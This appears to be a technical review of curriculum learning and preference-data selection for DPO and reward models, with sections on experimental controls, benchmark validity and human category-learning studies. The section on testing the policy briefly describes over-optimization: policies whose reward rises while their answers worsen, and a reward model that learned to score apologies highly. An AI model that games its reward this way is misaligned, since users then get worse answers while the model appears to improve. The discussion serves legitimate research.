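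To separate the effect of the order from the effect of the changed loss, the researchers ran the same sorted DPO stage three times, then either continued with DPO on the closest pairs, stopped, or switched to supervised fine-tuning. Sorting alone improved on random order. Compared with stopping, supervised fine-tuning clearly raised the length-controlled win rate but raised the raw win rate only a little, so most of the 20 points must have come from the sorted DPO stage or the better learning rate. The researchers think supervised fine-tuning helped by counteracting DPO's tendency to make answers too long.

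Another of their tests supports this division. They swapped the two groups, so that DPO trained on the closest tenth of the pairs and supervised fine-tuning on the next-closest tenth. The length-controlled win rate fell to 8.7%, below that of plain DPO, while the raw win rate was still 30.3%.

Part of the gain from sorting may come from filtering. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, and if one schedule covered a full sorted run, the rate would be below 4% of its peak for the last 7,387 pairs. Putting the close pairs last would then have nearly the same effect as leaving them out.

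It is also unclear whether the preferences in the close pairs taught the model anything. For a separate test, Pang and colleagues drew 4,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose two answers had identical ratings, which suggests that more than half of the 7,387 were ties. Supervised fine-tuning on a tie trains the model to copy one of two equally rated answers. They don't report a run fine-tuned on the rejected answers instead, which would have shown whether the choice of answer mattered.

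Training with DPO on 2,000 of the ties at a time lowered Llama's raw win rate from 10.2% to 6.3% when both answers were good and to 7.6% when both were poor. Mistral's rose from 1.2% to 2.4% with good answers and to 1.9% with poor ones.

Supervised fine-tuning helped only when it was used on a small share of the pairs. When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, which moved about half of the pairs to supervised fine-tuning, Llama's raw win rate fell from 36.7% to 2.6%. Fine-tuning on all of UltraFeedback's preferred answers, without any DPO, gave a win rate of 1.7%.

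The displacement explanation is also uncertain. Four existing remedies for displacement, including one that penalises any fall in the preferred answer's probability, did worse than plain DPO on Llama. Close pairs may hurt training mainly because their labels are arbitrary, which these remedies don't correct.

### What other studies mean by difficult

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao and colleagues take a simpler approach than MixDPO and discard difficult pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, trains six models on random halves of the data and scores each pair by its average DPO loss under the three models that didn't train on it. Keeping the easier half of UltraFeedback raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the gain came from excluding difficult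 pairs. Pang and colleagues also found that Selective DPO raised Llama's raw win rate by a large margin, but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower than with plain DPO.

A pair with a rating gap of zero is difficult by MixDPO's measure, but not necessarily among the most difficult by Selective DPO's, which ranks pairs by their loss. Selective DPO therefore removes pairs whose labels the model confidently contradicts before it removes ties.

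Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity and aren't mostly mislabelled. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't prevent the drop in performance, so those labels aren't mostly backwards. The pairs could still be ties, because reversing an arbitrary label produces another arbitrary label. Label smoothing with $q = 0.6$ also hardly changed the results. Better evidence for the capacity argument is that the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

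Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, tested ties and contradictions separately. They ranked pairs in two ways: by the signed margin under an external reward model, and by the implicit margin of a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 of the pairs. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs from the top, middle or bottom of each ranking. The table gives win rates, judged by GPT-4, on Reddit summaries, on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and on AlpacaEval after training on UltraFeedback.

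| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| External margin, most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margin, near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| External margin, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |

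Pairs with near-zero margins did somewhat worse than random pairs, and contradictory pairs did much worse. The training loss fell as quickly on the contradictory pairs as on the most positive ones, but levelled off early on the near-zero pairs. The model can evidently learn a reversed preference easily, so a high loss before training doesn't reliably show that a pair exceeds the model's capacity. Selecting pairs with high margins under both measures was the most reliable rule, with win rates of 83.3%, 90.3% and 91.7%.

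*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends nearly the opposite. It keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap under a chatbot already trained on preferences. On UltraFeedback, DPO on these pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 18.4%, the same as training on the full set and about one percentage point higher than training on a random 10%.

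The gradient weight keeps growing as the gap falls below zero, so the paper's argument that it peaks at a gap of zero holds only if no gap is negative. The method ranks gaps by their signed value, which puts negative ones first. If the scoring chatbot disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, the method selects only pairs where the chatbot contradicts the label.

So both teams trained on the most negative implicit margins in UltraFeedback, but Deng and colleagues got very poor results while Qi and colleagues got a small improvement. The scoring models may explain some of the conflict. A model trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs has learned the usual pattern of the dataset's labels, so a label it strongly contradicts is probably wrong. A separately trained chatbot may contradict a label because its preferences differ from the dataset's, in which case the label can be correct. Neither team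 tested this explanation, and they also trained different models on different numbers of pairs.

Huang and colleagues rank pairs by the size of the explicit margin minus the size of the implicit one. In the top pairs, a reward model gives the two responses clearly different scores, but the chatbot in training barely distinguishes them. This is close to Weinshall and Amir's recommendation to use examples that are easy for the best model and hard for the current one. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, training on the top 40% of pairs beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 for a Gemma model.

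Ignoring the signs of the margins protects the method against some wrong labels. In one pair, the reward model's margin was 6.2 in favor of a wrong answer, and the chatbot's was 5.5 in favor of the right one. A signed difference would score this pair 11.7, nearly seven times the average, but the difference in absolute values is only 0.7, which is below average.

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a pair's gradient matches the average gradient on a validation set. They divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by this measure and continued DPO on each. Training on the middle third steadily lowered the loss on test pairs. Training on the lowest third raised it, and training on the highest third lowered it at first, then raised it as the models overfitted to a narrow set of preferences. The measure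 was positively correlated with the implicit margin (0.67 for one model). The researchers also found that the same pair could help one model and harm another.

### Whether the results apply to explicit reward models

The label arithmetic applies to both DPO and ordinary reward models, since they use the same loss. Displacement is mainly a problem for DPO, because probabilities must add up to one, so lowering two of them raises others. A reward model can lower two scores without raising a third. MixDPO's remedy has no direct counterpart for reward models, because a reward model doesn't generate answers that it could be trained to imitate.

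Deng and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that, in both reward models and DPO, errors in the judges' rewards shrink the learned rewards towards zero, and that choosing pairs with large margins offsets this. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, for example, a true difference of 2 is learned as about 1.7. The errors shrink all differences by roughly the same factor, so a reward model still ranks the answers correctly. In DPO, the shrinkage leaves the chatbot closer to the reference model than it should be, although a smaller $\beta$ would also correct that.

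Only Qi and colleagues tested the same selection rule on both reward models and DPO chatbots. They trained each separately on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, a random 10% and the full set. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and the chatbots' length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, both in percent.

| Preference data | Reward model: smallest gaps | Random | Full set | DPO: smallest gaps | Random | Full set |
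|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps beat training on a random sample for both DPO and reward models. These pairs matched or beat the full set in DPO, but fell short of it for three of the four reward models. On the reasoning questions, the Skywork reward model scored 61% with the selected pairs and 84% with the full set. The DPO gains over random pairs are about a point each, roughly the standard error of one win rate.

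Gao and colleagues say that they validated their principle only for DPO. Unlike a chatbot trained with DPO, a reward model will later have to rank several answers from the same policy, many of them similar in quality, so it needs to train on close pairs. Soft labels and a tie option are therefore a safer first choice for reward models than discarding every close pair.

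## Testing whether the curriculum worked

A test of a curriculum should start from a written claim, because the same training run can support the claim that a curriculum speeds up early learning and contradict the claim that it improves the final network. Kommalage and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in five stages, starting with the easiest fifth of the images. After the first stage, it classified 69.8% of test images correctly, compared with 61.1% for a network that started with a random fifth. By the end of training, its accuracy was 86.1%, lower than the 89.2% reached by a network trained on the images in shuffled order.

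A team that says its curriculum works could be making any of four claims:

- Training is faster. The measure is the number of updates needed to reach a chosen accuracy, plus the cost of scoring.
- Final accuracy is higher once every version has trained until its validation loss stops falling.
- Accuracy near the boundary is higher, and accuracy elsewhere has not fallen by more than a stated amount.
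- A policy trained with the reward model gives better answers, according to judges who played no part in the training.

Before training anything, the team should choose its main claim and the smallest gain that would matter. It should also count the resources, including labels, used to score the examples. The teacher that found the easiest fifth of CIFAR-10 had trained on the labels of all 50,000 images, so the early lead doesn't show that a team could have labelled fewer images.

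### Control arms

Each control arm tests a different explanation for a gain.

| Control arm | How it trains | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Every example equally often, in random order | Ordinary training does as well |
| Random order, same pacing | The pool grows on the same schedule, but in random order | The gain comes from the small starting pool |
| Reversed | The same pacing, with the order reversed | Any sorted order does as well |
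| Constant share | Every batch has the curriculum's average share of near-boundary examples | The gain comes from how many such examples the model gets, not when |

Kommalage and colleagues ran three of these arms, with a learning rate that either decayed once over the whole run or restarted at each stage. These are the final accuracies, in percent:

| Training | ResNet-18, one decay | ResNet-18, restarts | VGG-16, one decay | VGG-16, restarts |
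|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 89.20 | 88.30 | 89.57 | 89.48 |
| Random order, same pacing | 84.44 | 87.30 | 88.05 | 89.01 |
| Easy-first | 86.13 | 87.53 | 87.86 | 88.75 |
| Hard-first | 79.94 | 86.43 | 87.18 | 88.64 |

In the first column, easy-first scores six points above the other sorted order, but only 1.7 points above random order with the same pacing, and three points below the shuffled arm. A team that ran only the two sorted orders would have reported a six-point gain for easy-first.

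However, the shuffled arm had an advantage. If an epoch is one pass through the open pool, the staged networks trained on 3 million images in 100 epochs, counting repeats, and the shuffled network on 5 million. The staged networks also saw the first fifth of the images 100 times and the last fifth only 20 times. Giving every arm the same number of updates would correct the total but not the unequal repetition. To correct both, the team can save the list of examples the curriculum drew, including repeats, and train the shuffled arm on that list in random order.

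A curriculum can also look efficient because it uses fewer training updates than the baseline. In *Architecture-Agnostic Curriculum Learning for Document Understanding* (2026), an easy-first schedule cut training time by about a third without lowering F1. Reversed and random orders did the same, so the saving came from training on less data. The experiment used three seeds and F1 scores were around 0.95, so it could have missed a small effect of order.

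The last stage of training also needs to be the same in every arm, which it wasn't in the Curriculum-RLAIF ablation. In the plan for 40,000 pairs, every arm can finish with the same 10,000 mixed pairs and the same learning-rate decay, so that only the order of the first 30,000 differs. But a shared last stage can erase a real effect of order, so a team whose claim depends on what comes last needs a separate experiment that varies the last stage.

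The report of any such test should include the learning-rate schedule. Restarting the learning rate narrowed the gap between easy-first and hard-first training on ResNet-18 from 6.2 points to 1.1. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* explains this kind of result by treating learning-rate decay as a way of averaging over the order of the data.

### Equal tuning

Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum Learning with Adam*, found that a poorly tuned baseline can make a curriculum seem to help. In the method they studied, a teacher network gives every training example a weight. The weights looked like a sensible curriculum, favouring low-loss examples early on, and training went faster. But training went just as fast when the researchers gave every example in a batch the batch's average weight, which removed all information about difficulty.

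The speed-up came from Adam, the usual algorithm for updating a network's weights. Adam divides a short running average of the gradients by the square root of a much longer running average of their squares. When gradients grow over time, the short average grows sooner, so the steps get longer. If a gradient rises linearly from zero over 1,000 steps, Adam's default settings make the last step about 1.5 times as long as it would be with a constant gradient. Easy-first schedules may lengthen steps in a similar way, since near-boundary examples have larger gradients than examples the model has already learned.

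With a well-chosen learning rate, plain Adam matched or beat the teacher's curriculum and beat the hand-made curricula that Weber and colleagues tried. Every arm therefore needs the same number of tuning trials over the same settings, including when the learning rate decays. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* found that tuning when new data entered did not make up for a badly timed decay. The team should compare arms under one shared learning-rate schedule to attribute a gain to order, and compare each arm with its own best settings to decide what to deploy.

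It also takes little work to check whether the schedule changed the order in which the model learned the examples. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, easy-first training and random ordering led networks to learn examples in about the same order, while hard-first training made them learn difficult examples sooner.

### Four test sets

Testing on a random sample of natural data, with the disputed items left in, measures the performance users will experience. The sample contains few borderline examples, so it can't on its own support a claim about performance near the boundary.

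Contrast sets, made by slightly editing an input, test the boundary directly. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) counts a model as consistent on a set only if it gets every item right. A safety classifier that flags both "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" has 50% accuracy on the pair and 0% consistency. All the edited versions of a request must go in either the training data or the test data, because a model could otherwise score well by memorizing versions it saw in training.

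Test pairs graded by difficulty show at which difficulty levels a gain occurs. The grades should come from human votes or a model that had no role in scoring the curriculum, because otherwise they will contain the scorer's mistakes.

Testing the model on data from a different source, such as another chatbot's answers or another company's users, shows whether it learned the distinction or patterns specific to one dataset. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow different users' preferences and whether their rankings stay the same when someone rephrases the prompt.

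### What reward-model benchmarks measure

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of pairs of answers that differ subtly. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most pairs. For the chat section, the researchers got it to insert a factual error, which people then checked. For mathematics and code, they sampled answers until they had one correct and one incorrect answer.

*RM-Bench* tests reward models on close pairs with reliable labels. In one pair, the correct answer states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47, which gives a predicted preference of 50.2% for the correct answer. The pair is near the model's boundary, but any physicist could label it confidently. The benchmark therefore provides little information about pairs on which people disagree.

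Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style. In Easy ones, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in Hard ones, the wrong answer does. The best reward model in the original test, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a model that relies on length or formatting would be expected to score high on Easy and low on Hard. Normal accuracy is the most direct measure of a near-boundary curriculum, because the Hard score also depends on how well the model ignores style.

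*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which require picking the one correct answer out of four. A model with an independent 80% chance of ranking the correct answer above each wrong one would succeed on only 51% of those prompts, so these scores aren't comparable with pairwise accuracy.

### How well benchmark scores predict results

A reward model can select the best of several answers from a fixed chatbot, or it can supply the reward in reinforcement learning (RL). Benchmarks predict results better for selection than for RL. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, tested selection. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models that write out their reasons.

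| Benchmark or measure | Use of the reward model | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2*, 113 reward models | Selecting from 16 answers | 0.87 |
| *RewardBench 2*, in *PRMB*'s counselling test | Selection | 0.63 |
| *PRMB* | Selection | 0.70 |
| *RM-Bench*, four reward models | RL | 0.55 |
| Original RewardBench, the same four | RL | 0.21 |
| Ranking accuracy, in Shang and colleagues' test | RL | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
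| Accuracy on three benchmarks, in Lai and colleagues' test | RL | 0.22–0.38 |

Several of these figures are unreliable. The p-value of 0.07 reported for *RM-Bench* is consistent with a sample of about 12 data points. These are presumably three types of task for each of four reward models, so they aren't independent. *PRMB*'s p-values are consistent with a sample of nine reward models, which is too few to distinguish 0.70 from 0.63.

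Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models for RL. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Policy performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. The arms of a curriculum experiment share a base model and prompts, so these mismatches shouldn't bias the comparison. A bigger concern is that a curriculum could raise a benchmark score by several points within the 49.8 to 68.5 range without improving the policy.

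Two reward models with nearly equal benchmark scores can have opposite effects on the policies trained with them. Lai and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, whose scores differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B had more often chosen the right answer for a reason that didn't match the reference explanation. On one benchmark, this was true of 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

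Shang and colleagues offer a more general explanation. RL tends to make an answer less likely when its reward is below the policy's current average, so a reward model that misranks two answers below that average usually does little harm. Accuracy measures that ignored such mistakes generally predicted the results better, though still poorly. A curriculum that teaches a reward model to rank two bad answers correctly could therefore raise its accuracy and leave the policy almost unchanged.

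### How large a gain the test can detect

At 80% accuracy on 2,000 pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{2000}} = 0.0089,$$

or 0.9 percentage points. If two runs have independent errors, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 1.3 points, and a 95% interval extends 2.5 points either way. A one-point gain is well within that range. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 25,000 test pairs for each run.

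Benchmarks vary greatly in size, which affects how precisely they measure accuracy. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists 16,038 pairs for PPE Preference, a set of human judgements, and 350 for the GPT-4o part of JudgeBench. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points for the first and 2.1 for the second.

Testing both models on the same pairs helps, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which the models differ. Suppose the curriculum raises the number of correct answers from 1,600 to 1,620. If the models differ on 200 pairs, with the curriculum model right on 110 and the baseline right on 90, the difference of 20 has a standard error of $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$ and could easily be chance. If they differ on 60 pairs, split 40 to 20, the standard error is about 8 and the p-value is about 0.01. *Better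 Call Reward* (2026) uses the test to compare a legal question-answering model before and after RL. Of 320 questions, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4.

The sample size should be the number of independent items. *RM-Bench* makes nine comparisons from each prompt, so its 1,327 prompts are a better guide to its precision than its 11,943 comparisons.

A paired test on two models shows only that those two models differ. To show that the curriculum caused the difference, the team has to repeat the training with several seeds, starting both arms from the same initial weights each time. If the gain varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average gain has to exceed about 1.2 points with three seeds, 0.6 with five or 0.4 with ten to be significant. These thresholds treat the test set as fixed, but resampling both the seeds and the prompts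 gives an interval for the average gain that also applies to new prompts.

### Calibration near the boundary

Accuracy is a weak measure for near-ties. The plan for 40,000 pairs would have about 200 near-ties among its 2,000 validation pairs. If judges pick the better answer in these pairs 54% of the time, a perfect reward model would match a single judge's label 54% of the time, and random guessing would match it 50% of the time. The standard error is 3.5 points, so a 4-point difference is too small to detect reliably.

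A calibration check compares the model's predicted probabilities with the judges' votes. If judges support the predicted choice 62% of the time on pairs where the model gives it 80%, the model is overconfident by 18 points. The team should calculate this gap separately for near-boundary pairs, because an average over the whole test set can hide it. If near-boundary pairs make up a tenth of the test set and the model is perfectly calibrated on the rest, an 18-point gap on those pairs produces an average gap of only 1.8 points.

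One panel of judges should choose the near-boundary pairs, and another should supply the votes for the test. If the team selects the pairs that five judges split three to two and then reuses those votes for the test, agreement with the majority will always be 60%, even on pairs that another five judges would split four to one.

A curriculum may change only the scale of the rewards. To find out, the team can multiply each arm's reward differences by a constant $b$ fitted to the votes on separate validation pairs, as in the plan for 40,000 pairs. A $b$ of 0.5 means the differences are twice as large as they should be. If the arms have the same loss after this correction, the curriculum affected confidence but probably not ranking. A safety classifier also needs a constant shift, in case the curriculum moved its boundary.

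The Ties section of *RewardBench 2* covers part of this problem, using questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. But multiplying every reward by ten leaves the result unchanged, so a good Ties score doesn't rule out overconfidence.

### Testing the policy

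Over-optimization occurs when a policy's reward keeps rising while its answers get worse. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. In *Better Call Reward*, the training reward rose from −0.35 at step 15 to −0.09 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%.

A reward model's test accuracy may not show whether the curriculum worked, because RL produces answers unlike those in the test set. The downstream experiment in *EnGRICH* (2026) is a good template. It kept the reward models fixed, used evaluators independent of them, and gave every policy the same starting weights, prompts, settings and generation budget. A team testing a curriculum should also save each policy at regular intervals, since one may do better early on but fail sooner. The team should compare how good each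 policy's answers get and how long it trains before they get worse.

Human judges are expensive, so researchers often use a larger "gold" reward model instead, first to label the training pairs and then to score the policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) attributes this design to Gao and colleagues. The design allows many repetitions, but it measures agreement with another model, so people should still judge a sample that includes the highest-reward answers. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies rewards for robots, found that an aggregate score could hide failure on the cases that optimization makes more common.

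### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-first beats hard-first but not shuffled training | The reversed order does harm, or staging cuts the number of updates | Shuffle the curriculum's own draws and train on them |
| Random order with the same pacing does as well | The small starting pool, not the scores | Try a higher learning rate with shuffled data |
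| The gain disappears when the baseline is tuned | Longer steps under Adam | Compare step sizes across arms |
| The gain appears under only one learning-rate schedule | The last stage or the timing of decay | Give every arm the same last stage |
| Accuracy rises near the boundary and falls on natural data | Forgetting, or a shift in class proportions | Measure errors by class, then add easy examples |
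| Accuracy on contrast sets rises but consistency doesn't | The boundary moved without separating the edited versions | Look at which version of each request fails |
| High Easy and low Hard scores on *RM-Bench* | Reliance on length or formatting | Test pairs matched for style |
| Accuracy rises but loss gets worse | Overconfidence | Fit $b$ and compare the losses again |
| The gain appears with only some seeds | Variation between training runs | Add seeds before changing the schedule |
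| The benchmark score rises but the policy doesn't improve | The gain is on pairs that matter little to the policy | Test pairs of the policy's own best answers |
| Reward rises while independent judges' ratings fall | Over-optimization | Read the highest-reward answers and test earlier checkpoints |

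## What experiments on human learners show

Perceptual learning is getting better, with practice, at telling sights, sounds or other sensations apart. Category learning is learning which group an item belongs to. A trainee dermatologist needs both, to see the difference between two skin lesions and to know which one to call malignant. Experimenters can usually set the difficulty of such tasks exactly and know the right answer to every item, so they can study the order of training examples without the label noise that complicates work on preference pairs.

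### Transfer along a continuum

Training on an easy discrimination helps people later learn a harder one on the same dimension, an effect called transfer along a continuum. For example, a listener who practices only on tones of 1000 and 1005 Hz may improve little at telling them apart. If the listener starts with 1000 and 1300 Hz and then moves on to closer tones, the 5 Hz difference becomes easier to learn. Narrowing the difference step by step is called fading. Like the 85% rule, fading makes the examples harder as the learner's skill grows.

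Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues (2017), in *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning*, trace the easy-to-hard effect to Pavlov, who demonstrated it in dogs with sights, sounds and touch. In a classic 1952 experiment, Lawrence gave some rats 30 easy trials before a hard brightness discrimination. They did better on it than rats that practised it throughout, even though they had spent part of their training on the easier trials. Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, report that Lawrence also found a gradual transition worked better than an abrupt one.

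Suret and McLaren also found the effect in people in 2003, using morphed faces. Wisniewski and colleagues trained people to distinguish birdsongs that differed in speed and compared four kinds of training: easy-first, hard-first, random order and constantly hard. Easy-first training gave the best discrimination afterwards and hard-first the worst. The hard-first and random groups had also practised on easy songs, so including some easy examples wasn't enough to match easy-first training. Recency could explain part of the gap between easy-first and hard-first, because the hard-first group finished on the easiest songs. But it can't explain why easy-first training beat constantly hard training, since both ended with hard songs.

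### The case for starting at the boundary

Spiering and Ashby (2008), in *Initial Training with Difficult Items Facilitates Information-Integration but not Rule-Based Category Learning*, reported nearly the opposite for one kind of category. Their participants sorted striped patches that differed in the frequency and tilt of their bars. On a plot of frequency against tilt, a diagonal line separated the categories. This boundary is hard to put into words because it requires weighing a number of bars against an angle. Psychologists call this an information-integration task, as opposed to a rule-based task, in which people can find the categories by explicit reasoning.

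One group saw patches far from the boundary first, then intermediate ones, then the closest. A second group saw them in the reverse order, and a third saw them in random order. All three groups then took a test on all the patches. When the boundary was diagonal, the group that started with the closest, hardest patches did much better than the other two. On a rule-based task, the order made no difference.

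Edmunds, Wills and Milton (2017), in *Initial training with difficult items does not facilitate category learning*, estimated from the published results that the hard-first group was about 15 percentage points ahead of the easy-first group on the final test. They estimated that it was already about 14 points ahead in the second stage, when both groups practised on the same intermediate patches.

Spiering and Ashby explained the result with a theory called COVIS, which assumes that people have two competing learning systems. The explicit system tests rules that a person can state, such as "many bars means category A". The procedural system gradually links what a person sees to a response, without a rule that the person can state. Adults start with the explicit system and switch only when its rules fail.

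A rule based on bar frequency alone or tilt alone correctly sorts 100% of the easy patches, about 80% of the intermediate ones and about 60% of the hard ones. Learners who start with easy patches therefore have no reason to abandon the rule until late in training, while those who start near the boundary see at once that it works badly and so switch to the procedural system sooner.

A 1988 study by Lee and colleagues also seemed to favour hard-first training. Each participant first saw the items that the previous participant had got wrong, then the rest, and later participants generally learned faster. Spiering and Ashby pointed out that the study had no common test at the end, so the order could have raised the scores without improving anyone's knowledge. Suppose everyone guesses with 50% accuracy during the first half of training, then knows enough to get 95% of easy items and 70% of hard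 ones right. Those who see the hard items first average 72.5% over the whole session, and those who see the easy ones first average 60%, although both groups know the same amount. Edmunds and colleagues accept this criticism and conclude that the 1988 study doesn't support a hard-first benefit for any kind of category.

### Four attempts to repeat the result

The final test in Spiering and Ashby's experiment has a confound that also affects the reversed runs in the Curriculum-RLAIF study. The hard-first group finished on easy patches and the easy-first group on hard ones, so a difference on the test could come from what people practised first or last. If the last stage mattered more, the result would even fit transfer along a continuum, because the people who had just practised on easy patches did better. The second stage doesn't have this problem, so Edmunds and colleagues concentrated on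 it in their 2019 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Experimental Psychology*.

Their first experiment repeated the first two stages with the original patches. The second replaced the patches with lines that differed in length and angle, and gave feedback in words instead of tones. In the third, each line appeared for only 350 milliseconds and the second stage included items of every difficulty. These changes lowered accuracy to about 80%, close to the original study's level, so that a ceiling on performance couldn't hide a difference. The fourth experiment repeated all four stages of the original. The table shows the results for the second stage, in percentage points of accuracy.

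| Experiment | People recruited | Easy-first minus hard-first | Standard error | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | +3.5 | 4.0 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 43 | +2.5 | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 38 | +1.3 | 2.7 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 55 | +0.9 | 3.8 | 0.09 |

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here the hypotheses were a hard-first advantage of about 14 points, give or take 7, and no difference. A Bayes factor of 0.07 means the data were about 14 times as probable if there was no difference as if there was a hard-first advantage. By convention, a factor below one third counts as evidence for no difference, and one between one third and three is inconclusive.

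These Bayes factors are evidence against the large hard-first effect that Spiering and Ashby reported. They are less informative about a small easy-first effect, which Edmunds and colleagues didn't find either. Averaging the four differences, weighted by precision, gives an easy-first lead of 2.1 points (95% interval about −0.7 to 4.9). The pooling is rough because the experiments used different items and tests, but the interval allows at most a very small hard-first advantage in the second stage, while an easy-first advantage of a few points remains possible.

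The results of the fourth experiment's final test were less clear. The hard-first group was 4.9 points ahead, with a standard error of 2.9 and a Bayes factor of 0.71. Edmunds and colleagues argue that if this gap is real, it probably comes from the last stage of training, because the groups were level in the second stage.

They also suggest how the original result could have arisen. The feedback tone was high for "wrong" and low for "correct", the reverse of what most people expect. In the first experiment, three people scored below 15% in the first stage. Guessing between two categories would give about 50%, so these people had evidently learned the categories but attached them to the wrong keys. If three people in a group of 20 score 10% instead of 90%, the group's average falls by 12 points, which is most of the effect that Spiering and Ashby reported.

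All three people who had reversed the keys were in the easy-first group. With them included, the hard-first group did better, though not significantly. In the fourth experiment, three such people were in the hard-first group, and including them removed the gap on the final test. The original paper doesn't make clear whether it excluded such people. Edmunds and colleagues asked for the trial-by-trial data but say they didn't receive a set that Spiering and Ashby wanted to endorse, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

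The two-system explanation also did poorly. In the second stage, a diagonal boundary best fitted most participants' choices, a pattern that COVIS attributes to the procedural system, so the theory implies that these people shouldn't be able to say what they were doing. But when Edmunds and colleagues asked them, nearly all described a rule, most often a complicated one with exceptions, and nobody reported going by instinct. A supporter of COVIS can reply that people invent such rules afterwards to explain choices they made in another way, and the experiments don't rule that out.

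The broader theory still has defenders. Ashby, Smith and Rosedahl (2020), in *Dissociations between Rule-Based and Information-Integration Categorization*, argue that the two kinds of task differ in more than difficulty, but that is a separate question from the order of training. The hard-first finding has also influenced other experiments. *Procedural-Memory, Working-Memory, and Declarative-Memory Skills Are Each Associated With Dimensional Integration* describes a sound-learning experiment in which each session began near the category boundary, on the grounds that this improves learning. The experiment also doubled the amount of training, so it can't show whether starting near the boundary helped.

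The only evidence so far that people should start at the boundary is one result, which four further experiments failed to reproduce. Those experiments didn't show the usual easy-first benefit either. Edmunds and colleagues suggest that the patches may not have been similar enough to one another. Bar frequency and tilt were also obvious from the start, and neither predicts the category well alone, so people may have needed much longer to discover the diagonal boundary.

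### Larger gains from hard practice

People do get better at a hard task by practising it, which is one well-supported advantage of hard practice. In *Differences in the Time Course of Learning*, Garcia, Kuai and Kourtzi (2013) taught people to judge whether a pattern of paired dots was radial, like the spokes of a wheel, or concentric, like ripples. The researchers could blend the two patterns by changing one angle, from 0° (purely radial) to 90° (purely concentric).

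Eight people practised with patterns at 35° and 55°, only 10° on either side of the midpoint. Another eight practised with patterns at 10° and 80°, which are easy to tell apart. Over three days, each person did 1,800 practice trials with feedback and 2,400 test trials without feedback on the 35° and 55° patterns. Both groups improved on the test, but the group with hard practice improved more. Another eight people had six to eight days of easy practice, but they didn't catch up with the hard-practice group because their improvement levelled off after about the fifth day.

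The people with easy practice were already close to perfect on their practice patterns on the first day, so the feedback had few mistakes to correct. What they learned still carried over to patterns they found much harder. Seven other people who took the hard tests without practice or feedback didn't improve significantly.

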